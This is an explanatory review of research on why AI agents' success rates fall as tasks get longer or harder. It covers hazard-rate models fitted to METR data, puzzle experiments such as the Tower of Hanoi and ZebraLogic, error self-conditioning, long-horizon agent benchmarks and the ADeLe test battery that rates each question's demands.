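In Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares an agent's chance of success. He uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

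Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. An exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard rate, would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes, but noise in the estimates could explain the difference.

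The constant hazard also explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace. If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months. But Ord estimates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

People did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the data combine results from people of differing ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

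### Hazards that change with task length

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption by fitting a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long the tasks can be, and the shape κ sets the direction of the hazard. With κ = 1 the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls, as it does for human infants, who are at greatest risk just after birth. Above 1 it rises, as it does for car parts that wear out. Three invented agents with the same 60-minute horizon show how much the shape matters:

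| Shape κ | Success at 15 min | Success at 240 min | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling) | 74% | 20% | 9 min | 3 seconds |
| 1 (constant) | 84% | 6% | 19 min | 52 seconds |
| 2 (rising) | 96% | under 0.01% | 34 min | 7 min |

A falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, so a lower κ is neither better nor worse in general.

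Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model in METR's data, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger and more capable models had longer time scales, but their κ did not clearly move towards the human value. He suggested that scaling reduces the overall rate of failure without teaching models to become more reliable as a task goes on. He also warned that the data are limited and that two correlated parameters are easy to overfit.

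Hamilton's Weibull curves fitted no better overall than METR's logistic ones. Each type fitted better for seven language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success but differ at the extremes. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 very easy tasks to distinguish a failure rate of 0.01% from a slightly different one.

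Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated κ was similar to that of other models, because its long 50% horizon and only average 80% horizon should mean an unusually low κ. He also noted that the Weibull curve's estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

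### Differences between tasks

Both Ord and Hamilton read the curve as describing what happens during a task. But METR's tasks are all different, and each appears at only one length. A falling hazard could therefore come from the mixture of tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 240 minutes on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard on each task. Its average success is 73% on 15-minute tasks, 58% on 30-minute tasks and 45% on hour-long ones. If all tasks shared the same constant hazard, 73% success at 15 minutes would imply 53% at 30 minutes and 28% at an hour. The average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Someone who fitted a single curve to these averages would wrongly conclude that the hazard declines as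 a task goes on.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. If a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has a shape of 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number, including values above 1, where the hazard rises. Logistic curves like METR's have the same ambiguity. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, but the curve fitted across tasks had a shape of 0.53, close to the values that persuaded Ord.

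Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. Two attempts at a 30-minute task expose the agent to 60 minutes of risk. If the hazard is constant within a task, the agent is as likely to succeed on both attempts as on one attempt at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the hazard rises during the task, the agent is more likely to succeed on both short attempts than on the long one, and if the hazard falls, it is less likely to.

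Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's public records of individual runs, an earlier one with 170 tasks and a later one with 228. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the earlier release, pairs of runs launched at different times gave intervals entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard, with estimated shape parameters between about 2 and 4.

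In the later release, the same comparison was possible for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten showed one, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. The evidence that the hazard rises is therefore much weaker than the argument against inferring a falling hazard from the curve.

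The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. If runs launched together share a technical fault, their outcomes will match too often and make the hazard seem to rise. Using runs from different times reduces this risk, but a fault could persist between them. Zhao must also assume that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of easy and hard kinds.

A genuine result above 1 could mean either that agents deteriorate as they work or that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as demanding for an AI. Hamilton's curves can still be used to estimate success on a mix of tasks like METR's, at least within the range where there are plenty of results. They don't support his suggestion that agents become more reliable once they have got through the first few minutes of a task.

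### A reported rise during the run

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) claims to observe directly that the hazard rises during a run. Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as updating account balances or following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. Mittal varied the number of steps and used a program to check the answers. The paper also reports that success follows a "geometric law", another name for the chain model.

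The two claims conflict, since a geometric law requires a constant hazard. The law fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but Mittal did not compare it with curves whose hazard rises or falls gradually.

The paper's projections don't follow from its law either. Mittal gives an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. Averaging separate curves for many models and tasks could produce figures like 42% and 24% through the mixture effect, because the few near-perfect model-task pairs would supply almost all the successes on long tasks. However, the paper doesn't describe this calculation.

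As evidence for a rising hazard, Mittal reports that average accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. These averages include runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal notes that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. The hazard rate is the chance of going wrong at a given step among only the runs that are still correct. If an agent had a constant hazard of 5% at each of 30 steps and could never recover, its average accuracy would still fall from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten.

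On the link-following task, some AI models' success falls faster than the chain model predicts. Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. The chain model would then predict about 76% with 16 links, but the actual rate was 13%. However, the study is weak evidence about the shape of the hazard. Another model's success rose from 7% to 33% between 4 and 16 links. The number of models with perfect or near-perfect scores with 2 links is also inconsistent, at eight of nine in the paper's text but seven in its table. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

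Sinha and colleagues measured the hazard properly by giving each model a correct history and checking its accuracy on the next step. Without written reasoning, the models were less accurate after 100 correct turns than at the start.

### Dependent errors, recovery and unequal steps

The chain model assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in certain runs, average accuracy per step no longer determines the length of task a system can finish. For example, a system that makes no errors in half of its runs and has 98% accuracy per step in the other half averages 99%. It completes 62% of 69-step tasks, compared with 50% if its errors were independent, and half of all 693-step tasks, compared with one in a thousand.

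Agents' results do cluster by task. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying a failed task will therefore help less than the chain model suggests.

The assumption that agents never recover matters even more. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its 50% length is 693 steps instead of 69. Better error correction can therefore extend the tasks an agent can complete as much as better accuracy can. A constant hazard doesn't prove that agents never recover, because an agent that repaired a steady share of its errors would also have a constant, though lower, hazard.

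Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response undid the damage.

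This is weaker evidence for the assumption of no recovery than it seems. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes errors that agents fixed on their way to success, and the study gives no estimate of how often agents recover. Also, a language model did the tracing. The early median doesn't show that the hazard falls, because agents often keep working after they go wrong, which lengthens the run and makes the error look earlier. One agent continued for 81 turns while it waited for a reply to a message sent to the wrong person.

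Steps also differ in difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the constant-hazard formula as a baseline for mathematical programming problems, but notes that many of them depend more on finding one good simplification than on avoiding slips in a long derivation. If a task has 100 routine steps, each done with 99.9% accuracy, and requires one insight that the system finds half the time, the chance of success is 45%, and perfecting every routine step would raise it only to 50%.

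If longer tasks also tend to contain harder steps, success will fall faster than it would from length alone, and researchers can't separate the two causes by comparing results from different tasks. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

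## Controlled experiments that vary difficulty

In data like METR's, long tasks differ from short ones in many ways besides length, so a falling success rate has several possible causes. A controlled experiment keeps the kind of task fixed and changes only its size or number of steps. Most of these experiments use puzzles, because a program can generate them at any size and check every step of an answer. A newly generated puzzle is also unlikely to appear verbatim in a model's training data.

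The Tower of Hanoi is a typical example. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and moves the others back on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

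The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is the same for any number of disks, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A plot of success against the number of disks can therefore show a sudden drop even if the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and one wrong move ruins the solution. It will solve the puzzle 86% of the time with 5 disks, 53% with 7, 28% with 8 and less than 1% with 10.

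### Accuracy collapse in four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they distrusted published mathematics tests. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, possibly because they had seen the 2024 questions during training.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
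|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 when n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

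"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off. It also compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with V3, a standard model with the same underlying network. The other models tested were o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

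On the smallest puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models scored higher. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero, which the researchers call a collapse.

Claude with reasoning solved the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time and the 8-disk version almost never. A constant error rate per move would produce a smaller drop. If "almost every time" means 95%, the same accuracy per move would give a success rate of about 66% with 8 disks. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with 10. Each move therefore seems to have been harder in the larger puzzles.

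*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known criticism, is a short comment that Lawsen credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus. One of its objections is that the study's limit of 64,000 tokens left the models too little room to write their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, that limit allows a full list of moves for roughly 12 disks. But most of the models failed before they reached 9 disks, and an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and has dropped an earlier calculation that assumed models wrote out the full list at every step of their reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper.

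Lawsen still argues that the models cut their answers short before they had to. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model's output described the pattern and then added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early can explain incomplete lists but not wrong moves. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

Other critics blamed randomness. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long list gives them more chances to make an unlucky choice. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick the most likely token. It then collapsed at 8 disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with random choice. So randomness was not the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most likely token can also be wrong. In Blocks World, the same change made R1 collapse at 4 blocks instead of 30.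 The size at which a model collapses therefore depends partly on how it picks tokens.

The original River Crossing experiment mistakenly included puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out. The main finding still holds, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes 11 moves.

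### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens that models spent on reasoning. The number rose with puzzle size at first, then fell as puzzles approached the size where the models' accuracy collapsed. The fall was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Most runs used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. The researchers see this decline as a basic limit on how well reasoning models can use extra inference compute.

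Lawsen argues that models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. The Twitter example fits this explanation, but it's only one example, and it concerns the final list of moves, not the reasoning before it. Neither paper tested whether the models would have succeeded if made to reason for longer. The fall in reasoning is well documented for these models, but its cause is unknown.

### Following a method or writing a program

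In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The researchers had expected the algorithm to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one.

Of the two tests, only the Tower of Hanoi result shows models failing to carry out known steps. Its algorithm determines every move, so a model only had to follow it. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to do a long search.

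Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rates and says there were too few trials for strong statistical conclusions.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data, and that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. Asking for a program also removes the variation in difficulty, because the same few lines of code work for 5 disks or 15. Still, the program test suggests that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out step by step, and someone who only wants the puzzle solved would prefer the program.

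The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across types of puzzle. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. Lawsen attributes this to the number of choices at each move, since the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for what to do next. Shojaee and colleagues think models have seen fewer River Crossing examples in training, and note that an 11-move puzzle has far fewer possible solutions to search than a 255-move one. Under either explanation, a longer puzzle can be expected to be harder only than shorter puzzles of the same type.

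### Larger models and repeated attempts

Shojaee's experiment did not vary model size, so it can't show how scaling affects the collapse. In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes on 1,000 logic puzzles. A typical puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants each have a different name, drink and hobby. The solver must use clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric" to work out who lives where and what they like.

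With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M ways to fill the grid before using any clues. Three houses with four attributes give 1,296 possibilities, and six houses with six attributes give about 10¹⁷. The researchers sorted the puzzles by this number into small (under a thousand), medium (up to a million), large (up to 10 billion) and extra large. They required every cell of the grid to be right. These are the percentages of puzzles that some of the models solved:

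| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, vote among 128 attempts | 84.7 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 attempts correct | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
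| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

Lin and colleagues call the fall from left to right the "curse of complexity", and conclude that a larger model helps little once a puzzle has more than about a million possibilities. The Llama results support a more limited conclusion. On small puzzles, the gain shrank from 28 percentage points between the two smaller models to 14 between the two larger ones, but on medium puzzles it grew from 10 to 12, which is the pattern a moving S-shaped curve produces.

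On large puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter models each solved 3 out of 200. Adding parameters alone would therefore not have been a practical way to solve these puzzles in 2024, though scores this close to zero can't show whether the larger model came nearer to a solution.

Repeated attempts helped much more if someone could recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o solved 2.5% of the large puzzles in one attempt. With 128 attempts, it produced at least one correct answer for 49% of them, but choosing the answer that agreed best with the others raised the score only to 7.5%. This gap can matter less for logic puzzles, where a simple program can check an answer against the clues, than for tasks where checking is as hard as solving.

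Reasoning models did the most to increase the size of puzzle that models could solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best standard model in the study, solved 4% of the large puzzles, while o1 solved 78%. The comparison slightly favours o1, because the researchers ran o1 three times and kept the best result.

Lin and colleagues also found a milder change in reasoning effort. They measured difficulty by the number of times a conventional logic solver ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack. OpenAI's o1-preview used about 400 reasoning tokens per contradiction on puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions. Beyond about 30, its total token count levelled off but did not fall, so the drop that Shojaee's team saw may not be a general feature of reasoning models.

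### Carrying out a known plan

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, were among those who argued that errors across chained steps put a basic limit on language models. As Lawsen summarises it, the argument uses the pⁿ formula, under which a model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would almost never write 10,000 in a row without an error.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail on long tasks because they can't plan or because they can't carry out the plan. In their running-total task, each turn names the words whose numbers the model must add, so the model doesn't need to plan. It doesn't need outside knowledge either, because the list of words and numbers stays in its context throughout. Any failure must therefore come from carrying out the steps.

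They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4 to 27 billion. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept a correct total for many more turns. The researchers saw no sign of diminishing gains, but did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from each family. Combining several answers from the same model helped less than using a larger model.

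This is better evidence about scaling than the collapse Shojaee reported, because it compares models of different sizes on the same task. However, the range of sizes is modest, and the task is much simpler than most real work.

### A model's own earlier errors

Accuracy per turn fell during the task, and Sinha and colleagues tested two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, they replaced a model's previous answers with invented ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

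Both causes mattered. Length alone lowered the accuracy of smaller models, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history contained no errors. More errors in the history lowered the large models' accuracy too. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will add another mistake to a text that is full of them.

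Self-conditioning can't explain when a model makes its first mistake, because until then its history contains no errors. It therefore doesn't affect the length of the longest task a model can complete perfectly. It matters for work in which mistakes can be fixed, because a model that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make another.

The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they used reasoning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for correct answers, or that the models may have worked out each turn without looking back at old ones. In models without reasoning, removing old turns from the conversation reduced the effect. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

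In a final test, the researchers put all the additions into one turn and measured the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, xAI's Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All five reasoning models came out in 2025, so the limit on this task rose a lot within a year.

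### Lengthening tasks for agents

Wang, Bai and colleagues applied the same design to agents in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026). Their benchmark, HORIZON, tests agents on using websites, running commands on a computer, querying databases and controlling a pair of simulated robot arms. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps an agent can't skip, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in more than 3,100 runs.

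Success fell with length in every domain, but not at the same point. Web agents failed after very small extensions, while agents working with commands and databases kept moderate success rates for longer. On the robot tasks, the fall was steep from the start. The table compares the robot results with what the chain model would predict if each level added one more independent subtask, as hard as the first:

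| Task length | GPT-5-mini, actual | GPT-5-mini, predicted | Claude Sonnet 4, actual | Claude Sonnet 4, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | – | 96% | – |
| Second | 41% | 86% | 26% | 93% |
| Third | 26% | 79% | 11% | 89% |
| Longest | 7% | 74% | 4% | 86% |

Both models did far worse than the prediction, so the tasks became harder in some way that the number of subtasks doesn't capture. This may be because the models had to write the whole sequence of arm movements before the simulator carried it out. An early movement that knocked a cube out of place would ruin everything after it, and the model would have no chance to notice. The rates are also imprecise, since each length seems to have had only about 27 trials (all eight rates are multiples of 1/27).

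For the web and command-line tasks, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a trial run. This ensures that the short versions are solvable, but it also selects tasks on which the model may have been lucky. Some of the drop in success at the next level could therefore have occurred even if the tasks had been no harder.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause and found that planning errors and lost information were common. One web agent read that a cancelled order had cost $365.42, then left the page without reporting the total. It went back and forth until it reached the limit of 60 steps. The researchers conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. But they tested only two models, one each from two companies, so they could not measure how much a larger or newer model would help. The gap between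 the two models narrowed on long tasks, which is expected because both scores were approaching zero.

In these experiments, the agent's history grew along with the task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, describes a study that changed only the history. Web agents succeeded on 40–50% of tasks with a short history, but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long one. The agents still had the information they needed, but they mostly lost sight of the goal or got stuck in loops. Some of the failure on long tasks therefore comes from the accumulated history, even if the remaining work is no harder.

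### From puzzles to ordinary work

Generating new puzzles makes memorised answers less likely, supplying the plan rules out poor planning as a cause of failure, and correcting the history separates the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes. These experiments don't establish a general limit on what models can do, because each limit they found applies to particular models on one kind of task and shifted with changes in model size, reasoning or even the random choice of tokens.

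The four experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their collapse points don't show where the strongest models of late 2026 would fail. Shojaee's revised paper used the same models as the original, and Lawsen gave newer models only the programming version of the puzzle. The evidence that limits move comes from the logic puzzles and long sums, so it doesn't show how far they have moved on the Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing.

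Ordinary work also differs from puzzles in ways that could make it easier or harder. A programmer can run the code, notice an error and fix it, whereas one illegal move fails a puzzle. An agent with a calculator doesn't have to add 2,000 numbers unaided. On the other hand, real instructions are often vague, and nobody may be able to check whether each step was right. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They point out that a real job may have several correct plans, which differ in the number of steps and the chance of error at each step. The number of steps is then not fixed by the task, so researchers need another measure of difficulty.

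## Tests that rate each question's demands

Counting steps is a way to compare the difficulty of puzzles of one kind, but not of a law exam and a geometry problem. Zhou and colleagues designed a test battery for such comparisons called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which they described in *Nature* in April 2026. They rate every question on the same 18 scales and use a model's answers to estimate its ability on each scale.

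### How a question gets its ratings

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the formal sciences. The last two cover volume, which is the amount of work, and "atypicality", which is how unlike familiar material the question is. Both make a question harder without requiring more thought or knowledge. A nineteenth number, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

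The rubric for each scale describes the levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three example tasks per level. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives some of these definitions. On most knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. The volume scale measures how long a task takes a competent person. Each level above the lowest means about ten times as much working time as the level below it, and level 5 starts at 16 hours.

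GPT-4o applied the rubrics to all 16,108 questions, which came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. It gave one question about a 58-year-old man a 5 for applied knowledge and a 4 for natural science. The question got 3 each for logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and atypicality, and 2 or less on the other 13 scales.

One objection is that the method is circular, because a language model rates the questions that language models then answer. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models tested. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) reply in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that the rating model only applies rubrics, which contain the judgment of human experts.

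Zhou and colleagues also checked the ratings against those of a human panel, which reached a consensus on 900 ratings, about 50 for each scale. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.86 against this consensus, DeepSeek-V3 0.83 and a small Llama model 0.74. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again, the agreement between its old and new ratings was 0.92.

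GPT-4o rated the main demand of some questions much higher than people did. For example, it gave "What are the results of fertilization?" a 4 for applied knowledge, while the panel gave it a 0. The researchers found no question whose main demand people rated two or more levels above GPT-4o's rating.

They also tested whether GPT-4o's rating errors were related to its own wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.06, which they interpret as little or no association. But the correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, so positive and negative values partly cancelled out in the average, and 50 questions per scale are too few to establish whether the errors are related. Replacing the rater is a better test, and with DeepSeek-V3's ratings, predictions of which questions a model would get right were almost as good as with GPT-4o's.

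### From answers to abilities

The study covered 15 models from three families. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from the early Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1, and five were Llama models. The other four were small "distilled" reasoning models, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of its larger R1 model.

Ideally, the success curve for one scale would use only questions that demand nothing else, but such questions hardly exist. Testing every combination of levels would take 6¹⁹ questions, more than 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues therefore count each question only towards the curve for its highest demand, or towards several curves if demands tie for highest. The question about the 58-year-old man counts only towards the applied-knowledge curve, at level 5.

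They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a logistic curve. They define ability as the area under this curve, which is usually close to the level at which half the answers are correct. Some curves use much more data than others, with about 7,000 questions for applied knowledge and about 290 for verbal expression.

Unlike item response theory, this method gives a model an ability score that doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. But it doesn't fully separate one ability from another. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science would probably fail because of the natural science, but the failure would lower its formal science score. The method also treats a question with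 a single level-5 demand the same as one with level-5 demands on every scale. If demands tend to rise together, each curve partly measures the other abilities.

Ability estimates for the strongest models have a further problem, because no question in the battery is rated above 5 but fitted abilities can go higher. To make every curve eventually fall, the researchers add an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit. This hardly matters for a model whose success drops between levels 2 and 5, but if a model still answers most level-5 questions correctly, its estimated ability depends heavily on the imaginary point.

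### Predicting success on a new question

Once a model has an ability on each scale, its chance of success on a new question can be calculated from the question's ratings. In the simplest version, Zhou and colleagues start with each scale separately. For ability *a* and demand *d*, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

They then combine the 18 results with a nineteenth value for how easy the answer is to guess:

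S = [(1/19) · Σ pᵢ^0.25]⁴

This is an average that gives extra weight to low values. Take the question about the 58-year-old man and an invented model with an ability of 4 on every scale:

| Demand level | Number of scales | Chance of success on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 4 (natural science) | 1 | 50% |
| 5 (applied knowledge) | 1 | 27% |

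If the value for guessing is 0.25, the formula predicts a 77% chance of success. That looks too high for a question that demands more applied knowledge than the model has, and it happens because the many easy demands outweigh the one that matters. Raising the model's applied knowledge from 4 to 6 would raise its chance on that scale from 27% to 73%, but the overall prediction only to 81%. For questions whose answers can't be guessed, the formula can't predict more than 81% for any model.

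The researchers' main method avoids a fixed formula. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on a model's past results, so that it learns which combinations of ratings lead to failure. They score the predictions by AUROC. This is the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

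| Ratings used | Questions like those in training | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Volume, atypicality and guessing only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last row uses only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. The detailed ratings predict much better than this on familiar kinds of questions, but only slightly better on new benchmarks, where prediction would be most useful. Six ratings predict nearly as well as 19 on new benchmarks. The third row shows that much of a model's success depends on features that have little to do with the ability a benchmark is supposed to test.

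The predicted probabilities were also close to actual success rates, differing by about 2 percentage points on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and the largest Llama model will succeed on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is probably an AUROC for familiar tasks instead, since it matches the predictions' AUROC of 0.881 for GPT-4o on questions like those in training. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time.

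Predictions were worse for the strongest model, o1. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, their AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.67 for o1, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o. The method may therefore work less well for today's models, nearly all of which are stronger than o1.

### Errors on easy questions

ADeLe followed earlier work on whether people can tell when a model will fail. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' errors with human judgments of difficulty on tasks that included addition and anagrams. Success fell with difficulty along a standard logistic curve, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. But larger models, and models trained more to follow instructions, still made errors on questions that people considered easy. They also gave wrong answers where earlier models had declined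 to answer.

A model can become more accurate but less reliable. In a hypothetical example, an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, while a newer one gets 75 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 5. When the newer model gives an answer, it is wrong 21% of the time, compared with 14% for the older one. Someone who can't check the answers might be better off with the older model.

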